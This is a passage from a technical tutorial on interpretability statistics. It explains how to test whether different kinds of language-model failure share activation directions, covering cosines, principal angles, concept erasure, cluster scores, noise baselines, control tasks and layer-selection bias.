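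A larger share for the first component doesn't necessarily mean that more failure types share a direction. If two of the five directions are identical and the other three are perpendicular to everything, the share is 0.40, although the first component is unrelated to three of the types. Two exactly opposite directions give a share of 1, because squaring removes the sign. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the decomposition to look for one direction behind a model's abstentions on several benchmarks. It uses this rather than a simple average partly because opposite directions would cancel in an average. It treats the first component only as a candidate and also checks its alignment with each benchmark's direction, which reveals any directions that are unrelated or opposite. The shares depend only on the pairwise cosines, so they have plain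 cosine's sensitivity to unimportant dimensions unless the researcher uses weighted cosines.

### Principal angles between subspaces

A single type of failure may shift activations along several directions, such as a different one for each dataset. Together they span a subspace, and principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, then

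$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i(U^\top V),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. For example, suppose recall failures shift activations within the plane of the first and second axes, and arithmetic failures within the plane of the first and third. The principal angles are 0° and 90°, which correctly indicates one shared dimension and one specific to each type.

How a researcher builds the subspaces matters more than the formula for comparing them. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared the subspace for a model's agreement with users who were wrong to the subspace for its agreement with correct statements. The first angle between them was 24° and most others were between 65° and 89°, so the paper calls the subspaces distinct. But it built them from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most within each kind of agreement, and these may have little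 to do with what separates failures from successes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that in a Gemma model, the direction that best separated sycophantic from other responses accounted for 0.1% of the variance, while the largest component of the remainder accounted for 46.6%.

Some comparisons of subspaces use only the component with the most variance from each. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the cosine between these components for sycophantic and genuine agreement fell from about 0.99 in early layers to 0.07 by layer 25. Such a cosine can be 0 even when two subspaces are identical and all the principal angles between them are 0°. This happens if the direction with the most variance in one subspace has the second most in the other.

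Two subspaces can also overlap because both contain something unrelated to the failures. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) tried to account for this by removing the variation aligned with the model's decision before comparing sycophancy on different subjects. The subspaces for many pairs of factual subjects, such as history and science, still overlapped moderately or strongly, while those for subjective questions overlapped less with the factual ones.

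### Erasure

Another way to compare two types of failure is to remove everything a linear probe can use to detect one type, then see whether a new probe can still detect the other. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for the first step called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the label.
2. Remove the component along $w$ from every activation, replacing $x$ with $x-\frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w$.
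3. Train a new classifier on the result, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

The number of INLP rounds can exceed the number of directions that encode the label, even though each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In the earlier two-number example, the difference of means was (3, 1), and the probe weights (1, 3) had an AUROC of 0.96. Removing (1, 3) leaves only the perpendicular direction (3, −1). The groups still differ along it, and a new probe reaches 0.86. INLP therefore needs two rounds to erase a single difference between two means.

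Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove gender from word vectors, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49%. They inferred that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender, but the number of rounds alone doesn't establish that. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, so information can survive in nonlinear form. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives a counterexample in which INLP fails to find the best solution.

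Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (a broad class of error measures), exactly when all the groups have the same mean. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It first subtracts the overall mean and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations, which is called whitening. It then finds the part of each whitened activation that correlates with the label, reverses the whitening for that part, and subtracts it from the original activation. For two groups, these steps reduce to

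$$r(x)=x-\frac{w^\top(x-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The method measures each activation along the probe weights and corrects it along the difference of means. In the two-number example, the average failure was (5, 3) and the average success (2, 2), so with equally large groups the overall mean is (3.5, 2.5). The average failure scores 3 relative to that mean, and $w^\top\delta$ is 6, so the method subtracts half of (3, 1). The average success scores −3, so the method adds half of (3, 1). Both end up at (3.5, 2.5).

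Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE on 18 parts of speech in BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions and a classifier still beat guessing. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with only two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction after whitening. Failure and success are two groups, so the number of directions LEACE removes can't show how many kinds of failure there are.

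Lee and colleagues reduced hallucination detection to chance by removing the difference of means. By the same theorem, this would defeat linear detection for any two groups, however complicated the difference between them, because it makes their means equal. The result therefore doesn't show whether the groups differ along one direction or several. A more informative result is that adjusting the difference of means for covariance was enough to close 73% of its gap to a full probe. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from handling noise better, which requires no second shift.

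But equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If three failures score 0, 0 and 3, and three successes all score 1, both groups average 1, but the failure scores higher in a third of the failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.33.

To compare types, a researcher can erase the direction for type A and train a new probe for type B. If both types share one direction, the new probe falls to chance, and if their directions are perpendicular, nothing changes. The intermediate cases are harder to read. In the idealised Gaussian case, erasing A removes only the part of B's shift that the two types share, so the new probe's AUROC is

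$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

With D = 2.5, it falls only from 0.96 to 0.92 when c = 0.6, and to 0.78 when c = 0.9. If a probe still works after erasure, then type B has some signal of its own, but the two types may still have a lot in common.

Ying and colleagues combined the approaches in a procedure they call Stratified INLP. It first trains on all types together and removes the directions it finds, then trains on each type separately to find any that remain. The procedure makes the general directions perpendicular, so finding several doesn't mean that a model has several independent general signals.

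### Silhouette and other cluster scores

Cluster scores measure whether failures of the same type lie close together. The silhouette of a point compares its average distance $a$ to the other members of its own group with its average distance $b$ to the members of the nearest other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The silhouette score, averaged over all points, ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 1 indicate tight, distant clusters. For each pair of clusters, the Davies–Bouldin index divides the sum of their spreads by the distance between their centres. It then averages the largest ratio for each cluster, so lower is better. The Fisher ratio divides the variance between groups by the variance within them. The adjusted Rand index compares the labels with groups that a clustering algorithm found without using them, and is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

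These scores can differ sharply. At layer 18, where Jain, Yost and Abdullah found the clearest separation between their agreeable characters, k-means clustering recovered the characters perfectly (an adjusted Rand index of 1), but the silhouette was only 0.365. Low silhouettes are normal in high dimensions because small random differences in many dimensions add up to large distances within every group. Suppose two groups each have a standard deviation of 1 in all 1,000 dimensions, and their centres are 10 apart. A linear probe would separate them almost perfectly, but the silhouette would be only about 0.02, because two points in the same group are typically 44.7 apart and two points in different groups 45.8.

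The scores also depend on the clustering algorithm. When Jain, Yost and Abdullah included the balanced character as a fourth group, k-means scored 1 at both layer 18 and layer 22. An algorithm based on links between neighbouring points scored 0.75 at layer 18 and 1 at layer 22, while one based on dense regions scored 1 and 0.71. Each character also had a fixed description in the prompt, which would make the groups easier to separate with any algorithm. The researchers partly addressed this by testing prompts without character descriptions, and a linear probe still identified the kind of agreeableness with 97% accuracy.

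In the layer where k-means separated the characters perfectly, their shifts from the balanced character had pairwise cosines of up to 0.87, so distinct clusters can have largely similar shifts.

### What each picture predicts

The table lists the ideal result of each measurement for the six pictures introduced earlier, plus the case of opposite shifts. These results assume plentiful data and equal scatter in all directions within every group, so the plain and weighted cosines are equal. A and B are any two types of failure, and the silhouette is computed with each type as a group.

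| Picture | Cosine between shifts | Transfer AUROC from A to B | First singular share, five types | Principal angles | New probe for B after erasing A | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 1 | Same as B's own probe | 1 | Near 0° | Falls to 0.5 | Low if shifts are equally long |
| Separate directions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | Near 90° | Unchanged | Rises with the size of the shifts |
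| Opposite shifts | −1 | Below 0.5 | 1, with mixed signs | Near 0° | Falls to 0.5 | Rises with the size of the shifts |
| Shared and specific components | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0.5 and B's own probe | Between 0.20 and 1 | Some near 0°, others near 90° | Falls, often only slightly | Rises with the specific components |
| Separate clusters | Any | Any | Any | Any | Any | High |
| Vector length only | Near 0, from noise | 0.5, as for B's own probe | About 0.20 | Near 90°, from noise | 0.5 before and after | Low |
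| No linear structure | Near 0, from noise | 0.5, as for B's own probe | About 0.20 | Near 90°, from noise | 0.5 before and after | Low |

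## How can high-dimensional geometry create false structure?

The predictions in that table assume plentiful data. A typical study has only a few hundred failures of each type, while each activation has thousands of dimensions. With so few examples for so many dimensions, two estimates of the same direction can look unrelated. Noise alone can also produce two directions that look alike. Researchers can calculate the size of most of these effects quickly and work out which results their data could produce by chance.

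### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Two random arrows on a sheet of paper often point in roughly the same direction or in roughly opposite ones. In thousands of dimensions this almost never happens. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a random unit vector each squared entry averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The vector's cosine with the first axis is simply its first entry, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. By symmetry, the same holds for any other fixed direction. The distribution is close to a bell curve, so the mean absolute cosine is

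$$E\,|\cos|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

With d = 4,096, a common width for models with about 8 billion parameters, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.016 and a mean absolute value of 0.012. A cosine of 0.01 between recall failures and arithmetic failures is therefore typical of unrelated directions. A cosine of 0.06 is almost four standard deviations from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the overlap is still tiny, with only 0.4% of each vector's squared length lying along the other.

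*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a measured cosine should be compared with a distribution of chance values, not with zero. One random vector isn't enough to estimate that distribution. In the paper's control, the average cosine between one such vector and a set of gradients was only about 0.000003, yet the 95% interval excluded zero. The gradients probably resemble one another, so a vector that happens to align slightly with one of them aligns with many.

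The formula also assumes that noise is equally strong in every dimension, which is false for language models. If the noise has variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along its main axes, the formula still works, but with an effective dimension in place of $d$:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Ying and colleagues estimate that their data have at most 100 effective dimensions. With 100, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.15 is unremarkable, although it would be almost ten standard deviations from zero with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers can avoid estimating the effective dimension by shuffling the failure and success labels within each type, recomputing both directions and their cosine, and repeating this a thousand times. This shows which cosines to expect by chance, because the shuffled directions have the same uneven noise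 as the real ones.

Even a baseline from shuffled labels can be too low, because meaningful directions in a model tend to be somewhat similar. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used about two million machine-written stories to compute difference-of-means directions for 1,036 contrasts, such as warmth against coldness. Random groups of these directions had an average cosine of about 0.07. The largest component common to all of them accounted for 23% to 25% of their squared length, depending on the model, and roughly separated good from bad. Two kinds of failure could therefore have a positive cosine just because both are bad. To check for this, researchers can compare that cosine with the cosine between each failure direction and the direction for an unrelated good-bad contrast, such as favourable against unfavourable product reviews.

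Subspaces need their own baseline because the smallest principal angle between them is well below 90° even by chance. For example, two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space have a smallest principal angle of roughly 55°.

### Noise hides a shared direction

Suppose recall and arithmetic failures shift activations by exactly the same vector $\delta$. A researcher estimates the shift separately for each type, from $n$ failures and $n$ successes that scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension. Each average has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/n$ per dimension, so the difference of two averages has $2\sigma^2/n$. Over $d$ dimensions, the noise adds about $2\sigma^2d/n$ to the squared length of each estimate. It adds almost nothing to their dot product, because the noise in one estimate is independent of the noise in the other. The expected cosine is therefore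 about

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+2\sigma^2d/n}.$$

If d = 4,096, σ = 1 and the shift has length 3, the true direction reaches an AUROC of 0.98. With 100 examples per group, however, the noise term is 81.9 and the expected cosine is 9 ÷ 90.9, or 0.10, so a researcher who measured the same direction twice could mistake the results for two different directions. The expected cosine rises to 0.52 with 1,000 examples per group and 0.85 with 5,000.

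A good AUROC doesn't rule out false structure. The direction estimated from 100 examples has a cosine of about 0.31 with the true one, but it still separates the two groups by 0.94 standard deviations and gives an AUROC of 0.75 on new data. If two failure types shared the same true direction, the probe for each would work fairly well, but the two probes would look almost perpendicular.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured this gap directly. With only 8 stories on each side of a contrast, their directions separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two independent estimates of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The formula predicts this rise, since it implies that $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the cosine between two estimates, grows in proportion to $n$. Going from 8 to 128 stories multiplies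 that ratio by 16, which raises a cosine of 0.39 to 0.91 and one of 0.47 to 0.93.

The control is the split-half cosine. A researcher divides the examples of one failure type into random halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine between them, preferably averaging over many splits. This understates the reliability of the full estimate, because, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) notes for averaged brain recordings, each half carries twice the noise. Doubling $n$ doubles $r/(1-r)$, which gives the Spearman–Brown correction:

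$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}.$$

With 200 examples per group in the earlier case, each half has 100, the split-half cosine is 0.10 and the corrected value is 0.18. Two types with an identical direction should therefore have a cosine of about 0.18 rather than 1. In general, the expected cosine between types A and B is the true cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{r_Ar_B}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the corrected values. Here, an observed cosine of 0.15 would imply a true cosine of 0.83, and 0.02 would imply 0.11. When the corrected values are this low, small errors in them greatly change the estimated true cosine, so collecting more examples is better than correcting the observed cosine.

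*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that a lack of similarity is real. It measured how irrelevant text in the prompt changed eight models' success on each question of a benchmark. The corrected reliability was at least 0.75 for every model. If irrelevant text affected the same questions in every model, the correlations between models should therefore have been at least 0.75, but they were close to zero.

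Comparing a cosine with its estimated ceiling can also keep researchers from overinterpreting a value below 1. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, told models how serious a missed diabetes case was compared with a false alarm. They then compared how activations shifted when missed cases were described as more serious with how they shifted when false alarms were. In the first 30 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine between the two shifts stayed close to the estimated ceiling, so the two directions were indistinguishable. In later layers, the cosine fell to about 0.8, and components specific to each kind of error appeared.

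With enough data, even very similar directions can be told apart. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between their warmth and empathy directions, but directions estimated from two halves of the stories for the same contrast had a cosine of at least 0.994. They compared neighbouring contrasts using different halves, so that shared noise couldn't raise the cosines.

Random halves of a dataset can agree merely because related examples fall in both. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) describes this problem in genetic experiments, where cells in both halves descended from the same ancestors. For genetic changes that had no effect, the correlation between halves rose from 0.08 to 0.24 as the number of cells grew, because noise fell while the inherited similarity remained. The Spearman–Brown correction then extrapolated from this spurious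 agreement. The same would happen if a researcher sampled ten answers to each question and put five in each half, or counted every token of an answer as a separate example. Splitting by question keeps related activations in the same half.

### Any labels separate a small dataset

If three points form a triangle, a straight line can separate them by label no matter how two labels are assigned. Four points in a plane can't always be separated this way, as in the earlier example where successes sit at two opposite corners of a square and failures at the other two. In $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labeling of up to $d+1$ points, provided they are in general position, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the others.

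The proof is short. A linear classifier has $d$ weights and a constant. Ask it to give a score of exactly +1 to each failure and −1 to each success. With $n$ examples, this is a set of $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns:

$$w^\top x_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

If $n\leq d+1$ and the points are in general position, the equations are independent and have a solution for any labels. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem also applies to larger sets and implies that half of all possible labellings are still separable when $n=2(d+1)$.

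Korun's GPT-2 experiments used three groups of 15 prompts, and GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. A linear classifier could separate those 45 activations perfectly even if the labels were random. With 1,538 activations, it could still separate them under half of all possible labellings. In a dataset this small, perfectly separating the training examples is therefore no evidence about failure types.

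The difference of means has the same problem, even though it involves no fitted weights. If two groups of $n$ activations come from the same distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, their averages differ by noise of length $\sigma\sqrt{2d/n}$. With $n = 15$ and $d = 768$, this is 10 standard deviations. Projecting the same 30 activations onto that difference therefore makes the groups appear 10 standard deviations apart, while new activations projected onto it show no gap.

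Researchers can expose false structure by computing a direction from some questions and testing it on held-out ones. Any step that relies on the labels, such as estimating a direction to remove or picking useful dimensions, must use only the training data. Lee and colleagues, for example, recomputed the difference of means in each training fold before removing it from the activations and testing detection.

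A second check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the entire procedure, including any selection of layers and settings. If it still scores well above 0.5 on held-out data, information is leaking from the test set. Both checks detect only overfitting, so a probe that relies on topic or wording instead of failure type passes them easily.

### Plots and tests can produce clusters

Many papers plot activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point close to its original neighbours. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that readers can't tell from clear clusters on such a plot how clustered the activations are.

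t-SNE converts each squared distance into a weight relative to the point's other distances, so adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the weights. Suppose two points in the same cluster are 1 apart and two points in different clusters are 3 apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes the distances 31.6 and 31.8 and lowers the silhouette score to 0.004, but the possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same. Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly this effect on real data, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance.

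The clusters in that example are real, and a linear probe could find them; the plot only exaggerates their separation. Bergam and colleagues also studied points that are almost equally far apart and so have no meaningful clusters. They produced strikingly different plots by changing the squared distances among 200 such points by at most 1%. They chose those changes deliberately, so random data won't produce every such plot, but random points in high dimensions are close to this unstable arrangement. With 768 independent dimensions of unit variance, the distances between points average 39 with a standard deviation of only 1. In another test, adding one point at the centre of the data was enough to stop the plot from showing two genuine clusters.

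UMAP, a popular alternative, has the same basic problem. Bergam and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that any method that maps data to a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbours for almost all inputs. A plot can suggest a hypothesis, but researchers should compute cluster scores from the original activations. They should also plot random points with the same covariance as the activations, using the same settings, to see how much apparent structure the method adds.

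Finding clusters and then testing whether they differ can also produce a false result. If we draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split them into those above and below zero, the two halves average about 0.8 and −0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. In a standard test, these averages are 13 standard errors apart, which looks like overwhelming evidence for two groups.

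A second dataset doesn't solve this problem, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) point out in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. If a researcher assigns each of 100 new numbers to the group with the nearer average, the cut falls near zero again and the same gap reappears. Gao and colleagues instead calculate the p-value only over datasets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) addresses the harder case where the covariance must also be estimated. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends the approach to clusters inside neural networks, although its worked example is a piecewise-linear network, and transformers aren't piecewise linear. Studies of failure types can often avoid the problem by defining the types before looking at activations.

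### Reusing the same successes creates similarity

A researcher might compare several types of failure with the same set of successes. Suppose the averages of two failure types, $a$ and $b$, and the average of the successes, $c$, contain only independent noise of the same size. The directions are $a-c$ and $b-c$. Their dot product is about $\lVert c\rVert^2$, because the other terms average to zero, and each has a squared length of about $2\lVert c\rVert^2$. Their cosine is therefore about 0.5, even though neither direction contains any signal.

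With $n$ failures of each type and $m$ successes in common, the expected cosine between two pure-noise directions is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If two failure directions are computed against the same successes, noise alone gives them an expected cosine similarity of 0.09 when there are ten times as many successes as failures of each type, and 0.8 when there are a quarter as many. Using separate successes for each failure type removes this effect.

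The next table adds this to the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and shifts of length 3. It shows the expected cosine between two failure types whose true shifts are either identical or perpendicular.

| True shifts | Successes | 100 per group | 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Identical | Same set | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Perpendicular | Separate | 0 | 0 |
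| Perpendicular | Same set | 0.45 | 0.08 |

With 100 examples per group, failure types with perpendicular directions look much more alike if they share the same set of successes than types with identical directions do if each has a separate set. A reader who compares cosines from two papers could easily reach the wrong conclusion if only one reused its successes.

More data will remove this noise, but it won't help if the successes are unrepresentative. If all the successes come from easy questions, every failure direction will partly point from easy questions to hard ones. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes the same problem in experiments that alter one gene at a time and subtract the average of unaltered control cells. When the control average was biased, the effects of different genes looked alike. In simulations, a prediction that ignored which gene had been altered scored better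 as the controls became more biased. For failure types, the natural remedy is to compare failures with successes from the same dataset and of similar difficulty.

### Common components and centring

Activations share a large component regardless of the text. Suppose this component has length 10, and recall and arithmetic failures each add a component of length 3, perpendicular to it and to each other. The raw averages then have a cosine of 100 ÷ 109, or 0.92, even though the components that distinguish the two failure types have a cosine of 0. The agreeable characters in *Gotta Catch them all* were an example. *The Delta Gap* (2026) gives a parallel from cell biology, where a genetic change typically affects 10 to 100 of about 5,000 genes. Predicted and observed gene activity can correlate strongly because most genes haven't changed, even if the predictions for the affected genes are poor.

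Subtracting the average success activation from the average failure activation removes their common component only if it is equally large in both groups. Suppose this component has length 100 and is 2% smaller in failures of every type, perhaps because failed answers are longer. Each failure type's shift then includes a part of length 2 in the same direction. If the type-specific parts also have length 2 and are perpendicular to that direction and to each other, any two shifts will have a cosine of 0.5. Matching answers for length and token position helps, as does recomputing the cosine after removing the average activation's direction from the shifts. If the similarity disappears after that removal, it came from the common component, which might also contain some real failure signal.

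Centring on the wrong average causes the opposite error. *Diversity by Design* suggests using all the altered cells as the reference instead of the controls. For failure types, this would mean subtracting the average of all failures from each type's average, which would remove whatever the failures have in common, including any shared failure direction.

It also forces the results to look opposed. Let $u_1,\dots,u_k$ be the averages for $k$ types after subtracting their overall average, and suppose that they have equal length $L$ and that every pair has the same cosine $c$. They must add up to zero, so

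$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i u_i\Big\rVert^2=kL^2+k(k-1)L^2c,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad c=-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

The choice of reference point can make the same failure types look similar or opposed. If five types all differ from successes by the same component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared component and to the others, then every pair has a cosine of 0.9 when measured from the successes. Measured from the average failure, every pair has a cosine of −0.25. With the same setup, this second cosine would be −0.5 for three types and −1 for two.

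The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot even without noise. In the earlier tetrahedron example, the shifts have cosines of 0.5 when measured from one corner and −0.33 when measured from the centre. Neither value indicates whether the four corners are related. Centring on the average of all types is reasonable for studying how the types differ, but the neutral cosine for k types is then −1/(k − 1), not zero. To test whether failures share a direction, researchers need to measure from matched successes.

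### Control tasks

A probe can score well on a held-out test by recognising something other than failure. If a model answers each question several times and usually gets the same questions wrong, a probe could identify the question and predict the label it usually had in training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this kind of memorisation. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

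| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise random labels nearly as well. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Its higher accuracy on layer 1 may only reflect how easily a probe can recognise words there.

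For failure types, a researcher could randomly label each question "right" or "wrong" and apply that label to all its answers. A high score would show that the probe can succeed by recognising questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Their probes predicted whether patching an activation into another run would recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often. In one control, they gave every activation at the same position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels within each position, so position alone could not explain any advantage of the real probe over this control. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

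Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe learned the task by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method scored 74% on a control task, only 20 percentage points below its score on real parts of speech, even though other tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. Activations contain word identity, so even a random label that depends on the word is, in a sense, already in them.

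Another control keeps the labels but replaces the model with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which brain-scan software found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. A simple probe on its activations still predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on held-out sentences, because the activations of a random model still carry information about the input words. If a failure probe does equally well on a randomised copy of a model, its score is not evidence of anything the model learned.

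### What can the wording alone predict?

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares published probes with decoders that never see a model's activations. For tests of truth directions, these decoders received only short sequences of words and letters from each statement. Their best score is the floor, meaning what the wording alone predicts. The ceiling is the best score possible from all the available information, and the gap between them is the headroom. A probe's score then becomes a share of that gap:

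$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

A probe accuracy of 0.9 is 80% of the way from floor to ceiling if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, but it is no better than the floor if the floor is 0.9.

Garg applied this to the truth datasets from Marks and Tegmark. Accuracy from wording alone was close to chance on most of them, including 0.46 on statements about cities, but it reached 0.99 on "larger than" statements and 0.97 on "smaller than" statements. A decoder can score this high without comparing any numbers, because a statement ending in "than ninety-five" is usually false if it says "larger" and usually true if it says "smaller". A probe trained and tested within either dataset therefore shows little about truth.

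Testing transfer between datasets is more informative, because wording that helps on one dataset may not help on another. The table compares Garg's wording-only decoders with Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes on two LLaMA-2 models. Scores are accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
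| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that these models have a truth direction that works across subjects. A decoder given only the wording does not transfer from numbers to translations, while the probes transfer almost perfectly.

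The last row weakens the earlier finding of opposite truth directions for number comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter model. The wording-only decoder fails in the same way as the probe, because its cues reverse when "larger" becomes "smaller". The opposite directions may therefore come from the number words rather than from truth. In the larger model, the probe's accuracy is 0.55, which is far above the floor but close to chance, so the direction no longer reverses but doesn't transfer well either.

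In the third row, the floor of 0.35 comes from a decoder that had memorised pairs of cities and countries, whose labels flip when "not" is added. A linear decoder scored 0.47. The larger model's 0.37 is below that, so wording that a linear decoder can use doesn't explain the reversal.

Some other published results are weaker evidence. Probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but classifiers that used only the wording of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written those conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the attributes could be inferred from the text. Garg concludes that the probes can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users. Data in which researchers instruct a model to flatter, refuse or fabricate could have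 the same defect.

A better decoder could raise Garg's floors, so a probe that beats the floor may still rely on wording that the current decoder missed. For the truth probes, Garg also set the ceiling to 1 because there was no way to estimate it.

Conversely, a direction may not depend on wording even when wording is enough to predict the label. In Scherbakov and colleagues' stories, word counts alone separated the two sides of a contrast with a median AUROC of 0.986. Shuffled labels gave 0.48 to 0.50, so this control didn't reveal that wording predicted the labels. But when they replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten contrasts with neutral nouns and recomputed the directions, eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The lowest was 0.78. Masking tests whether a direction depends on particular words, which a floor can't do.

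A low probe score is also hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task where that score was known. After a change in the data, a probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best possible R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after, so its lower R² isn't good evidence that the activations had become less informative. Similarly, a recall probe can score lower on a second failure type because the activations contain less information about that type, even if both types share a direction.

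### Choosing the best layer afterwards

A probe's score varies from layer to layer, so researchers often test every layer and report the best one. Some of that layer's advantage will be luck. For $n$ failures and $n$ successes that are truly indistinguishable, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}.$$

With n = 15, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.11, and the best of 32 independent layers would have an expected AUROC of 0.72 even if none contained any signal. With n = 2,000, the standard deviation is 0.009 and the expected best is 0.52. Neighbouring layers are correlated in practice, so the real bias is smaller than these figures suggest.

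Lee and colleagues' results fit the large-sample case, since their datasets had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. Picking the best layer after seeing the results gave an average AUROC of 0.952. Choosing five layers by cross-validation within the training data and averaging their probes gave 0.954, and always using the middle layer gave 0.941. Picking the layer after seeing the results gained them nothing over choosing layers within the training data, although the comparison isn't exact because averaging several probes also helps.

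False structure is more likely when researchers choose a layer by the result they want to show. Choosing the layer with the lowest cosine between two failure types will exaggerate their separation, and choosing the layer with the best transfer will exaggerate what they share. The number of comparisons grows quickly if the search also covers token positions, probes and principal components. Testing 50 components in each of 12 layers would give about 30 results with p < 0.05 by chance. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the cosine on another, or by reporting every layer.

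### A short checklist

For a claim that failure types share a direction, or that they don't, a careful researcher would:

- fix the failure types before looking at the activations, and split the data by question;
- report the split-half cosine for each type, with the Spearman–Brown correction, next to the cosine between types;
- measure each type from its own matched successes, never from the average of all failures;
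- compare cosines with those from shuffled labels and from unrelated contrasts;
- test every probe on held-out questions, and rerun the whole procedure with shuffled labels;
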